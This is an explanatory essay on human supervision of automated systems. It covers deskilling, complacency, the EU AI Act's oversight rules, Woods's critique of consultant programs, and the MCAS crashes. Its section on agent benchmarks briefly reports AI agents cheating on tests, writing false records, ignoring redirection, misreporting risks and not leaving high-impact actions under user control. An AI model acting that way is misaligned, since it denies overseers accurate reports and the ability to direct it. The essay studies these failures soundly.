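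Drivers of partially automated cars also monitor an automated process on public roads. According to Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, some earlier studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on, and others did not.

### Skills that fade

The clearest recent evidence for loss of skill in professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to detect adenomas at the end of 2021. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after the centres introduced it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

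The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If AI caused it, doctors who got used to the tool had become worse at searching without it.

The study was observational, with no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Two features of the data suggest that something else had also changed. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, against 795 in the first, so doctors may have been working faster. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of patients even when using AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. Loss of unaided skill would not explain this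 lower rate unless doctors were also searching less carefully when using AI.

Simple disuse also seems an unlikely explanation, because the doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, and three months is a short time in which to lose a skill built on thousands of procedures. They may instead have developed a habit of waiting for the machine to point things out, which could fade faster than a lost skill could be regained. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then tested all of them without it, could separate these explanations.

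To study how people first acquire a skill, Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz shortly afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write the code, but this comparison is weaker because they chose how to use it.

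The result is relevant to Bainbridge's worry about the second generation of operators, since a programmer who has always had an AI assistant may never gain the knowledge needed to supervise one. The study covers a single session, so it cannot show whether people who learn with AI catch up later.

### Machines that are almost always right

Writers on algorithmic decisions use the term "control problem" for the difficulty human supervisors have in staying engaged enough to step in safely as a machine becomes more reliable. They attribute it to four causes: the machine works too fast or in too complicated a way to follow, attention wanes, people become complacent, and skills go out of date. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and training does little to reduce it, so they propose working around it.

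By this account, a person can safely monitor a clearly unreliable machine, because people stay alert when they expect mistakes. A nearly perfect machine that is much better than a person is also safe, because it hardly matters if the monitor stops watching. The dangerous machines are those in between, which are right often enough that people trust them but wrong often enough to do harm. The remaining solution is to divide the task, giving the machine only the parts it does better than people and leaving the person with real work.

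An example with invented rates shows what the claim does and does not imply. Suppose that a monitor catches a smaller share of errors as the machine improves, and never interferes with a right decision:

| Machine's accuracy | Errors in 10,000 decisions | Share the monitor catches | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,000 | 70% | 600 |
| 99% | 100 | 20% | 80 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 10% | 9 |

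In the table, fewer errors remain as the machine improves, even though the monitor becomes almost useless. Complacency alone is therefore no reason to choose a worse machine. The harm comes from underestimating the risk. An engineer who measures the monitor's catch rate with the poor machine and assumes it will hold for the good one expects 30 errors to remain at 99% accuracy, but 80 do. If each error is a collision, that difference could decide whether anyone should use the system.

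Staying vigilant with a poor machine also has a drawback, because the person has to do most of the work. Bainbridge mentions a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help, since they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer only added to their workload. Poor machines also improve. A tool that needed constant checking last year may now be right 99% of the time, and its supervisor's attention may have slipped without anyone noticing.

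"Nearly perfect" also has to hold for each group of cases, since a monitor who has stopped watching won't notice the exceptions.

### Laws that require a monitor

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and border control. The oversight should suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate, the people responsible must be able to:

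- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The second person adds little protection if both people start from the machine's answer and are inclined to accept it.

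The Act originally applied these requirements from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2027 to those built into products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Ben Green (2022) objects to rules of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which surveys 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made by a machine alone, some stress that officials may depart from the machine's advice, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that the policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which evidence suggests people cannot reliably do. Green also argues that the policies do harm when they fail, because a nominal overseer makes a faulty algorithm seem safe to adopt and lets agencies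 and vendors shift responsibility to that person.

Article 14 addresses part of this. It places the duty on the designer, so a provider whose system gives operators unreadable output cannot meet that duty by adding a stop button. But it also calls for overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, and awareness is a weak remedy because the bias affects even experts and resists training. The article itself also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a company could satisfy much of it with training and a good interface without ever learning whether its overseers notice errors.

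Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm, then show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption. This shifts the burden of proof to the agency. It would also delay some useful systems, because experiments on oversight take time and the system may change while they run.

### What a monitor is good for

A human monitor is easier to justify when the job is to stop a machine than when it is to catch all its errors. Taking over requires current skill and a detailed picture of the process, but stopping may require only noticing that something is badly wrong. A technician who hears a pump grinding can press the stop button without knowing which bearing has failed. This works where a halt is safe and causes little loss, and where there is time to press the button. It fails in an aircraft, or in financial trading too fast for a person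 to follow.

Monitoring also has some value even when the monitor misses most errors. In the example with 99% accuracy, a monitor who catches one error in five prevents 20 errors in every 10,000 decisions. That is worth a salary if each error would injure somebody. But if the monitor too often stops the machine when it is right, the review will fall below the threshold at which it does any good.

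Accountability is a separate argument for involving a person, because people who lose a benefit or a job through a machine's decision need someone who can explain it, reverse it and answer for it. An official who reviews complaints can do this days later, with the file open, without having to spot the error as it happens. But accountability does not justify blaming the monitor for failures that nobody in that position could have caught. Machines built to work alone often leave people with responsibility but no real authority. The organisation that chose the system can be accountable whether or not anyone was monitoring it.

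Bainbridge's remedies aim to keep the person capable of acting. Operators could control the process by hand for a short time each shift. Where that is impractical, they could practise on simulators, which should teach general strategies for unfamiliar faults, since nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a pace that people can follow, even when a faster method exists. The first remedy may not be enough. In the colonoscopy study, doctors did almost half of the procedures without AI, and their detection rate still fell, though something other than lost skill may have lowered it.

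Simulators can also show how well people monitor. A hospital or plant could introduce known failures in training and record how many the staff notice, how long they take and how often they stop a process that is working normally. Bainbridge advised against adding artificial failures to the working system, because operators would stop trusting it. The exercise should also include the usual other tasks and long quiet periods, since monitors who expect a failure within the hour will do much better than those who have been waiting all year.

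## Why machines built to work alone make poor tools

An autopilot or a plant controller can observe and act by itself, so people's job is to watch it. People do different work with a program that only produces answers, and Woods analysed that work in 1985. His example was the kind of computer consultant the technician had for the pump. It asks for readings, ranks the possible faults and waits for the user to accept or reject the result.

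He traced its weaknesses to builders first designing a machine to solve problems alone and thinking about the user afterwards. This left the user to supply the data, carry out the decisions and reject wrong answers. Interface design came to mean making data entry easier and helping the user accept the solution.

### What the consultant leaves to its user

The program's rules determine which question comes next and when there is enough data for an answer, so a technician who notices something outside those questions has nowhere to enter it. Two developers of medical software suggested in 1983 that physicians should be able to report facts they considered important, even if the program made no use of them. Woods cited this as an example of how far designers would go to get users to accept their programs. He thought that when people refused to use a program, the cause was very often a design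 fault, such as giving the program control of the session, rather than stubbornness.

Human advisers can make the same mistake. In 1980 James Alty and Mike Coombs studied people who took their problems to a university's computer advisers. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser asked for specific information, thought it over and gave a solution with little explanation. The solution usually worked, but it often solved a narrower problem than the one the person had. In the better meetings, the two shared control. An experienced user who knew the task and a specialist who knew the computer worked out together which facts mattered, and each learned something about the other's field.

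The person using the program is also responsible for the outcome but has little practical authority over it. The technician can overrule the program in principle, but in practice can only accept or reject its answer, and Woods expected people to settle into doing one or the other. Some would find reasons to distrust the machine and always reject its answer, while others would never overrule it because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. He called this a double bind. People who refer a problem to a human specialist generally hand over both authority and responsibility.

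Blame can lead technicians to follow a program they think is probably wrong. Suppose a technician thinks there is a 60% chance that the program is wrong and their own diagnosis is right, and a 40% chance of the reverse. Overruling the program is then better for the pump. But if managers blame a technician twice as much for overruling a right answer as for following a wrong one, the expected blame is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for overruling and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for following, so a technician who wants to avoid blame will follow the program. In general, if a mistaken override brings b times as much blame as mistakenly following the program, a technician minimising blame will overrule it only when more than b/(b + 1) sure that it is wrong. That threshold is 67% when b is 2 and 90% when b is 9.

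Hindsight makes this worse. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) write that an investigator could later fault the same person for rejecting advice that turns out to be right, following advice that turns out to be wrong, or failing to solve the problem alone after correctly doubting the advice. Calling the output "advice" does not remove the bind, because the program has already done the part of the work that shapes the decision.

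Workers can face the same bind without a computer. Woods and colleagues summarise Larry Hirschhorn's study of a nuclear power plant where, after the accident at Three Mile Island, managers ordered staff to follow written procedures word for word. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other, and official changes took a long time. Workers would be wrong whether they departed from a procedure or followed a bad one. They coped by working covertly, which one called "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". A hospital or bank that tells staff to follow an algorithm unless they can justify an exception may also lead them to work covertly, and its records would then overstate how much they agree with the algorithm.

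Filtering the machine's answers is difficult, and the machine does little to help. Woods noted that researchers in 1985 knew very little about how well people could do it or how much expertise they needed. A user might notice that an answer looks odd for the type of problem, or remember where the program usually fails. The output can also mislead. These programs typically gave each possible fault a score that looked like a measurement but often only ranked the faults. A score of 0.8 for a worn bearing and 0.4 for a cracked casing did not necessarily mean that the bearing was twice as likely. The scores also don't show what to do first, since a technician may sensibly check for a crack that could burst the casing before turning to the likelier fault.

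Some commercial developers had their own reasons to give users little help. Woods had heard developers worry that competitors could use explanations, which at the time were lists of the rules a program had applied, to copy the program. Others feared that users who learned to diagnose faults from good explanations would leave and compete with their employer.

The user could instead solve the problem separately and compare answers. Woods objected that this produces a redundant system, in which both partners do the same work, when a diverse one might be more reliable. The user also saves no time, and if the answers differ, the comparison doesn't show which one to believe.

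Finally, the design relies on the user to catch the program's errors. This filtering requires skill at diagnosis, and a user who only filters gets little practice at it. Woods saw this as closely related to the loss of skill among people who monitor automated plants.

### Five unfinished wires

To show how these problems combine, Woods quoted a 1984 account of computer-aided circuit design by Aryeh Finegold. An experienced designer had to either let the program do the whole layout or do it all by hand. If the program left five wires unconnected, the designer was supposed to finish the job without knowing why the program had put the other components where it had, or why it could not place the last five wires. The designer therefore had to think through the entire problem from the start.

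In a layout with 1,000 wires, the program would have connected 99.5% of them. But that percentage is a poor measure of the remaining work, because the last wires are likely to be the ones that the rest of the layout blocks. Connecting them may mean moving dozens of others, and the designer cannot see why the program placed each of those where it did. The designer would have been better off with a program that stopped at the first blocked wire and showed what was in the way, even if it had connected far fewer wires by then.

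This example is an anecdote, and layout programs have improved greatly since 1984, but it shows that solo tests leave out the time a person needs to understand work that somebody else has almost finished. However good the machine is, a person still needs some of that time whenever it fails and they have to take over from where it stopped.

### Technicians with an expert system

Woods predicted that a person with such a consultant would rarely outperform the machine alone, and might do worse. In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied technicians who used an expert system, a program that reasons from rules collected from specialists, to look for faults. Like the hypothetical consultant, the program controlled a question-and-answer dialogue with its user.

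In *Behind Human Error*, Woods and colleagues report that this way of working was very brittle when complications arose. Technicians had to cope with unusual conditions, mistakes in following the program's instructions, and errors in the program itself. They did any problem solving of their own outside the dialogue, which gave them no way to enter their conclusions. Woods helped write both the prediction and the test, and the later summary describes how the system failed but not how often. The study therefore supports his account of how such systems fail better than it supports any claim about how often they do.

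Research on written instructions supports the same account. Nuclear operators who followed paper procedures in simulated and real accidents made two kinds of mistake. Some kept following the steps after circumstances had made them unsuitable. Others recognised that the steps would not work but adapted them badly, for example by missing a side effect. Woods and colleagues conclude that blaming operators for both kinds of mistake puts them in a double bind.

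More detailed instructions help only up to a point, because writers can't foresee every exception and text that covers the rare cases gets in the way of the common ones. In a 1984 experiment by Smith and Goodman, people assembling an electrical circuit made more mistakes when they had only a list of steps than when the instructions also explained how each step related to the circuit's structure and function. People can reason from such an explanation when a step fails, but a consultant that outputs only the next step or the final answer doesn't give them one.

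### Seeing what a machine is doing, and changing it

A machine is easier to work with if it has two properties that it would not need to work alone. Observability is how easily a person can see what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. Directability is how easily a person can change what the machine is doing while it works. The circuit designer's program had neither, because it displayed only the finished layout and did not let the designer intervene until it had stopped.

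For a coding agent, a summary at the end gives some observability, but a plan shown before the agent starts gives more, because the programmer can object before the agent builds on a wrong assumption. An agent is directable if the programmer can interrupt it, tell it to keep an old function for another team, and rely on it to follow that instruction an hour later. A stop button alone provides very little directability because it lets the programmer end the work but not correct it.

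In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues use Woods's phrase "strong silent automation" for capable machines that do not give people the signals they need to predict and control them. They also distinguish two meanings of autonomy that designers often confuse. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to do the job without help, and self-directedness is its freedom to act without outside control.

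Problems arise when a machine's freedom and ability are out of balance. A machine with much freedom and little ability causes trouble because people trust it too much. One with great ability and little freedom is underused. Engineers on NASA's early Mars rovers worried about the cost of failure, so a large team controlled the rovers in detail and rarely used their full capabilities. Bradshaw and colleagues warn that even a machine with great ability and great freedom can be hard to work with if nobody can tell what it is doing.

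In 2004 Gary Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and two colleagues had made a longer list of requirements in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. They start from a tacit agreement among people who work together that each intends to keep working toward the shared goal and will tell the others if that changes. A machine in the team should be predictable and directable, make its status and intentions obvious, and be able to interpret those of its partners. It should also be able to negotiate goals, help people direct their attention, and limit the effort of coordination.

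These requirements can conflict, so they are more useful as a list of questions than as a specification. For example, a machine that reports every step is easy to observe but demands attention, and asking before each action makes a machine easy to direct but takes more time than it saves. The list comes from research on human teams and on accidents with automation, and it does not show how much each requirement matters. Measuring that would take experiments in which the same machine works with people in different ways.

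### Programs that criticise a person's plan

One way to avoid the consultant's problems is to reverse the roles, so that the person proposes a solution and a critiquing program comments on it. The program might warn that a step requires something the person has not done, remind them of relevant information, or point out a side effect. Woods recommended this approach, along with graphic displays that show the problem in a form the person can reason about. In his view, a good consultant is a member of the problem solver's staff, and the problem solver remains in charge.

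The person still does the analysis, which keeps their skill in use. The program also needs less knowledge than one that must solve the whole problem. A program with a single rule, that technicians should check a bearing's alignment before replacing it, could be a useful critic even though it could not diagnose anything.

*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020, first published in 1996) compared two ways a computer can help identify the antibodies in a patient's blood, which blood banks need to know to choose a safe transfusion. A technologist tests the blood against samples of red cells and rules out antibodies according to which samples react. Each of 32 certified technologists worked with one of two designs. In the more conventional design, the computer completed parts of the analysis when the technologist asked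 it to. In the other, the technologist did the analysis and the computer critiqued it along the way.

Technologists made 29% more errors with the design that completed parts of the analysis than with the one that critiqued them as they did every step themselves. This happened even though the first design was much closer to a tool than Woods's consultant was, since technologists chose when to use it and received only partial results. One possible reason is that people who rule out an antibody by hand look at the evidence for it, as the pilots who drew their own routes looked at the weather along each leg.

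This was a pilot study, though, and its groups were so small that a few people could account for much of the difference between them. It compared the two designs only with each other, so the 29% does not show whether either group would have beaten the computer working alone.

The review formula also shows when it helps to have the machine critique the person's answers. Suppose the person is right 70% of the time alone, and the critique leads them to correct 60% of their wrong answers and spoil 5% of their right ones. The pair is then right 84.5% of the time. The critique improves accuracy as long as it is more than 2.3 times as likely to lead the person to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. For a person reviewing a machine that is right 90% of the time, that ratio has to be more than nine.

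If a machine can solve the problem alone and is right 90% of the time, using it only to critique a person's decisions is augmentation without complementarity, and patients or customers would do better if the machine decided. Critiquing is easiest to justify where the machine can't do the whole job, where a person must understand the decision well enough to answer for it, or where the person needs to keep the skill. The language model that checked clinicians' notes in Nairobi fits the first case, because a person still had to examine the patients.

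### Do an agent's solo scores predict how it works with others?

Current AI agents have removed part of the problem that Woods described. An agent that can search a company's files and run programs collects much of its own data and carries out its own decisions. The programmer no longer has to gather that data but still has to judge the result, which may be a large code change delivered all at once. The METR trials measured how long developers took with such tools, but did not test whether the agents that performed best alone also worked best with people.

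To measure that, researchers have to test an agent both alone and in a team. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, using 240 tasks built from accident reports, clinical cases, coding problems, negotiations and similar material. Each model attempted a task first alone with all the facts, then in a team where nothing went wrong, and finally in a team where one member caused a problem. That member followed a branching script so that every model faced the same difficulty. The other members were language models. The researchers scored each model only on the tasks it had solved alone.

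The problems fall into eight types. In one, a teammate knows the fact that decides the answer but does not realise it matters, so the model has to keep asking. In another, the team needs something that is nobody's job. In a third, the model takes over from a weaker one that has cheated on the tests or written a false record.

All 18 models did worse when a teammate caused a problem, by 20 to 47 points out of 100. The table gives six of them, with their scores on two of the eight types:

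| Model | Tasks solved alone (of 240) | Team score, all eight types | Seeking information | Taking initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 238 | 76.5 | 91 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 227 | 71.0 | 92 | 72 |
| Grok 4.7 | 220 | 55.6 | 24 | 23 |
| GLM-5.3 | 216 | 45.8 | 44 | 6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 201 | 59.9 | 52 | 52 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 186 | 65.3 | 74 | 54 |

Grok 4.7 solved almost as many tasks alone as Claude Opus 5.5 did, but was far worse at getting facts out of a teammate. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 34 fewer tasks alone than Grok 4.7 but scored nearly ten points higher in a team. Wu, Pappu and colleagues also found that models with nearly the same general capability differed by up to 11 points as teammates. More reasoning effort added at most 5.7 points.

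Models that solved more tasks alone generally also had higher team scores, which goes against a strong version of the claim that machines built to work alone make poor tools. The correlation between the number of tasks solved alone and the team score is about 0.83 across all 18 models, and about 0.68 without the two weakest. A buyer could therefore use solo scores to rule out weak models, but not to choose among strong ones.

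The five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reported misconduct by a teammate every time and almost always refused unsafe shortcuts, but in conflicts they reached the best deal for the team only 14% of the time. When they took over work in which a weaker model had cheated, their success rate fell from 97% to 81%. The circuit designer had to take over work in a similar way, and machines too have trouble with work that another machine has left in a bad state.

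The teammates in this test were scripted, so they had no other work to do and could not misread a message. The scores therefore measure whether a model behaves as a good teammate should, not whether a person would finish sooner or make fewer mistakes with it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to ordinary use in *RealCLI*, although their user was also scripted. They gave agents 101 tasks to carry out by typing commands, each in two versions. In the first, the agent received complete instructions and worked alone. In the second, it received only part of them, and a simulated user supplied the rest along the way, corrected the agent, changed requirements and decided whether to authorise risky steps. They tested 11 models, each with three programs for running agents.

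Adding the simulated user left the overall pass rate about the same, with gains for some models and types of task and losses for others. The result shows that agents could gather the requirements from a conversation about as well as they could read them in one document. It does not show that a user's involvement is worthless, because the simulated user knew nothing beyond what the complete instructions contained.

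Liu and colleagues found that high task scores did not imply good collaboration, and that agents with identical pass rates could differ sharply in how they treated the user. In the terms used above, agents were easier to observe than to direct. They did relatively well at making their plans and results understandable, checking their work and recovering from failures. They were weak at accepting redirection, reporting risks and limits accurately, and leaving high-impact actions under the user's control.

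The scoring was strict. An agent passed a situation only if it met every item on a checklist, and it earned credit for that type of situation only if it passed at least 75% of the time. An agent that handled a change of requirements correctly 74% of the time scored the same as one that never did. The low scores are therefore stronger evidence that agents were unreliable at these things than that they were incapable of them. A user who has told an agent not to delete something needs it to follow that instruction reliably.

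Recordings of real people at work would be better evidence than the two simulated tests. *Kolab* (2026) collects such recordings, in which professionals work with agents on problems they chose themselves and rate the agent's steps. It cites earlier work by Shen and colleagues arguing that an agent that does a task well alone will not necessarily collaborate well, which the simulated tests also suggest. Nobody has yet shown how much the difference between working well alone and collaborating well affects a person's time or accuracy.

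### When delegating is enough

Many people do not want a collaborator. They want to hand over a job and get it back finished, and a machine that works well alone suits them. Whether that saves effort depends on how hard the result is to check and what happens when it is wrong. If writing the request takes s minutes, checking takes k minutes, the result is acceptable with probability p, and putting a bad result right takes r minutes, then the person spends on average:

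time = s + k + (1 − p)r

This assumes that checking catches every bad result. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes by hand, writing the request takes 5, and the machine succeeds 80% of the time:

| Situation | Minutes to check | Minutes to put right | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests show whether it works | 5 | 60 | 22 |
| Someone must read and understand it | 35 | 60 | 52 |
| The same, and a failure is hard to untangle | 35 | 120 | 64 |
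| The machine shows its reasoning and stops when stuck | 20 | 30 | 31 |

In the first row, the person needs to know almost nothing about how the machine worked, and delegating saves nearly two thirds of the time. In the third row, the case of the five wires, delegating takes longer than doing the job by hand. In the last row, the machine succeeds as often as in the third, but the job takes half the time because the person can check the work faster and pick it up where the machine stopped. Observability therefore helps a great deal when work is slow to check and little otherwise.

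Raising the machine's success rate to 95% also helps, cutting the time in the third row to 46 minutes. But 40 of those minutes are spent writing the request and checking the work, which a higher success rate does not shorten. Unless the work becomes easier to check, the only way to save that time is to check less, which brings back the complacency of people who monitor reliable machines.

The user's attention is the scarce resource in this kind of work, because someone who has delegated a job can do something else while the agent runs. *JarvisBench* (2026), a test of an assistant that works between a user and AI agents, measures how efficiently the assistant uses that attention. It divides the gain in the result, as a fraction of the full score, by the number of times the assistant asks the user for a judgment. If an agent would score 60 out of 100 alone and reaches 80 after two questions,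 the efficiency is 0.1 per question. Every question counts whether or not the answer helps, and one that leads to a worse result lowers the figure. The measure therefore rewards an assistant for asking only a few useful questions, a skill that an agent tested only on finishing work alone has no chance to learn or demonstrate.

Plain language has made machines easier to direct and has largely ended their control over what a person may bring up. Woods's consultant accepted only answers to its own questions, whereas a programmer can now tell an agent to stop, explain itself or try another approach, in any words and at any time. But directability also requires the machine to change course and keep to the new instruction, and the agents that Liu and colleagues tested were weak at this. Instructions in plain language leave much unstated. Woods and colleagues point out that a human listener fills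 the gaps with knowledge of the world and acts on what the speaker intends. An agent that fills them wrongly, or takes the words too literally, may appear to accept a direction and then not follow it.

The same system can also play several roles. In 1983 Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe adapted a medical consultation program to criticise users' plans. Today one model can be a tool, a critic or an autonomous agent, depending on what the programmer asks for. Woods's argument is therefore about how a person and a machine divide the work, and it need not apply to the machine itself. "Built to work alone" describes a program that offers only one way to divide the work, or a model that its developers have tested with only one.

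A versatile tool still leaves the choice of role to the user, who will often take the quickest option. On a busy day, a technologist who can either do the analysis with a critic or have the computer do it will be tempted to leave it to the computer. The software's designer also makes part of the choice by setting the defaults, such as whether an agent shows its plan before it starts or only a summary when it finishes.

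## The gap between a model and the situation it is used in

Plumbers close a valve upstream of a factory's pump to replace a length of pipe. The pump's control program has readings for pressure, temperature and vibration but none for valves. When the pressure falls, it treats the pump as worn and runs it faster to compensate. This is wrong because a pump without enough liquid can overheat and seize. The technician walked past the plumbers that morning and would have stopped the pump.

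The program's response would have been reasonable for a worn pump. The context gap is the difference between the model a machine acts on and the actual situation, parts of which people may know. People use two versions of this idea, and they lead to different advice.

### Two versions of the idea

Woods and Hollnagel developed the older version in a 2006 book. Woods (2015) summarizes it in *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*. Literal-minded machines cannot determine whether their model of the world matches the world they are in, so people have to align the two or repair the gap. In a typical failure, the automation does the right thing for the world in its model but is in a different one, and people don't notice in time. In this version, the gap is a mismatch at a particular moment, so on an ordinary day, when the pump program needs only its three readings, there is nothing to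 repair.

The phrase "literal-minded" comes from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), he applied it to decision-making machines that cannot learn. He compared relying on them to a horror story in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death. *God & Golem, Inc.*, a later book, extends the warning to machines that learn. A machine set to win a war game will pursue victory even if its own side dies out, unless the definition of victory includes survival.

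Wiener was mostly concerned with goals that leave out what people take for granted, whereas Woods is concerned with a false picture of the world. The pump program would be literal-minded in Wiener's sense if it wrecked the pump by following instructions to maintain pressure at any cost. It is literal-minded in Woods's sense when it responds to a closed valve as if the pump were worn. Wiener came closer to the second meaning when he wrote that the rules of war games never catch up with the facts of real war.

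In the second version, Hebert's, machines start from a narrow definition of their environment and people start from the broad situation. On the blog My bad opinions, Hebert adds that the machine's definition can widen as the machine gains autonomy but stays limited, and that in practice each side keeps updating the other. This gap exists every day, even when it does no harm. The factory could reduce it before anything goes wrong, for example by connecting the program to the plumbers' work calendar.

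Woods (2002) had already connected the two ideas in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*. He wrote that people and computers start from opposite points and tend to fall back to them unless someone outside keeps putting in effort. The calendar helps only as long as plumbers enter their jobs and someone repairs the connection when it breaks.

Woods's version leads a designer to ask who would notice a mismatch and whether they could step in soon enough. Hebert's version also leads the designer to ask what information the machine should have before it acts. Suppose a new software release causes errors. Undoing it is often safe, but may not be if the release also changed the database, and leaving a service down can be better than corrupting its data. An agent without this information may act when waiting would be best. Hebert therefore suggests either automation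 that needs a person's input before it acts, or a fast way to switch off several automated systems at once. Operators also have to remember what information each system has, which gets harder as the number of systems grows.

### Why people may have to close the gap

The argument for relying on people has four steps:

1. Every model leaves something out.
2. Some of the omissions matter.
3. A machine cannot detect this from inside its model.
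4. Somebody outside the model therefore has to.

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith gave the fullest defence of the first step, arguing that a model is useful only because it ignores most of the world. A program that calculates drug doses needs the patient's weight but not their taste in music. Some traffic lights detect waiting cars with metal detectors under the road, which bicycles often contain too little iron to trigger. Smith once saw a tractor caught halfway across a junction when the lights changed, because the system was designed for faster vehicles. A system based on a partial model still acts in the whole world, so the things its model leaves out can affect the result.

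The management theorist Russell Ackoff described how omissions get into a model. His 1979 paper, *The Future of Operational Research is Past*, criticised his own field, which uses mathematics to improve organisations' decisions. *Problems of Quantitative Models in Large Management Information Systems* quotes his view that managers face "messes", changing systems of problems that affect each other. Analysts extract a single problem from the mess, so their model omits the rest.

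Ackoff also argued that the optimal solution of a model is not the optimal solution of the problem unless the model is perfect, which it never is. Suppose the factory uses 800 bearings a year. Placing an order costs $100, and storing a bearing for a year costs $4. If the factory orders Q bearings at a time, the yearly cost in dollars is:

cost = 100 × 800/Q + 4 × Q/2

The equation gives 200 bearings as the cheapest order, at a yearly cost of $800. But the storekeeper knows that the storeroom is damp and bearings rust there, which raises the true storage cost to $16 per bearing per year. Ordering 200 then costs $2,000 a year, while ordering 100 would cost $1,600. A better method of solving the equation would still give 200, because the equation leaves out the cost of rust.

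The model is still useful. If the factory used to order 400 bearings at a time, it was spending $3,400 a year, so the model's imperfect answer saves $1,400. Ackoff and Sasieni wrote in *Fundamentals of Operations Research* that when a model represents a problem well, its best solution is a good approximation and considerably better than the procedure it replaces. They advised checking this by comparing the two.

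Other omissions have much larger consequences. On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland signalled a large Soviet missile attack. The station's radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon, which the designers had not foreseen. The officials who met to assess the threat held back because the system was new, international tension was fairly low, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

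Smith used the Thule alarm to support the third step of his argument about program verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. In 1985 this was possible only for programs of up to a few hundred lines. Researchers have since verified far larger ones, but the argument does not depend on size. The specification and the program use the same model of the world, so the proof shows only that they are consistent with each other.

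Smith describes a program that must find two numbers whose product is C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but doesn't help a user who wanted 2 and 7. Similarly, a proof that the Thule program was correct would not have revealed the problem with the moon. Simulations have the same weakness, because the simulated world also comes from the model.

This shows that designers cannot prove in advance that a model fits the world, but a running machine may still notice a mismatch. Smith pointed out that a robot reaching for a wheel can use force sensors to check whether the wheel is where its model puts it. Such feedback requires suitable sensors, some means of revising the model, and enough slack to recover from small mistakes.

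For the last step, Wiener gave a reason to want a person in the loop. People usually get what they want by comparing intermediate results with what they expected, so they can turn back before it is too late. They lose that chance if nobody can inspect the machine until it has finished. Designers can make a machine fail safely, for instance by having a faulty pump empty itself instead of bursting, but only against dangers they have already recognised.

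### Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, the flight software worked as designed, but it was responding to a danger that did not exist.

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Boeing added it to push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too large. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air flight, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. On the Ethiopian flight, it began giving false readings shortly after take-off. MCAS therefore pushed the nose down on both flights, although neither aircraft was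 pitching up dangerously.

Pilots could correct the stabiliser with electric trim switches on the control column, but MCAS moved it faster than the switches did. MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilots released the switches if the reading was still high. The Lion Air pilots countered it more than twenty times before they lost control. Their corrections were strong evidence that something was wrong, but the software used them only as a signal to reset.

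The Lion Air crew could not have identified MCAS as the cause of the nose dropping, because the manuals and training did not describe it. Boeing had not classified MCAS as critical to safety, which made relying on a single sensor seem acceptable. In 2015 a Boeing employee had asked whether one faulty sensor could set it off, but the design did not change. An alert meant to show when the two sensors disagreed did not work on about 80% of the MAX fleet. The false reading also set off a stall warning and warnings about speed and altitude, so the crew had to interpret several alarms while the nose kept dropping.

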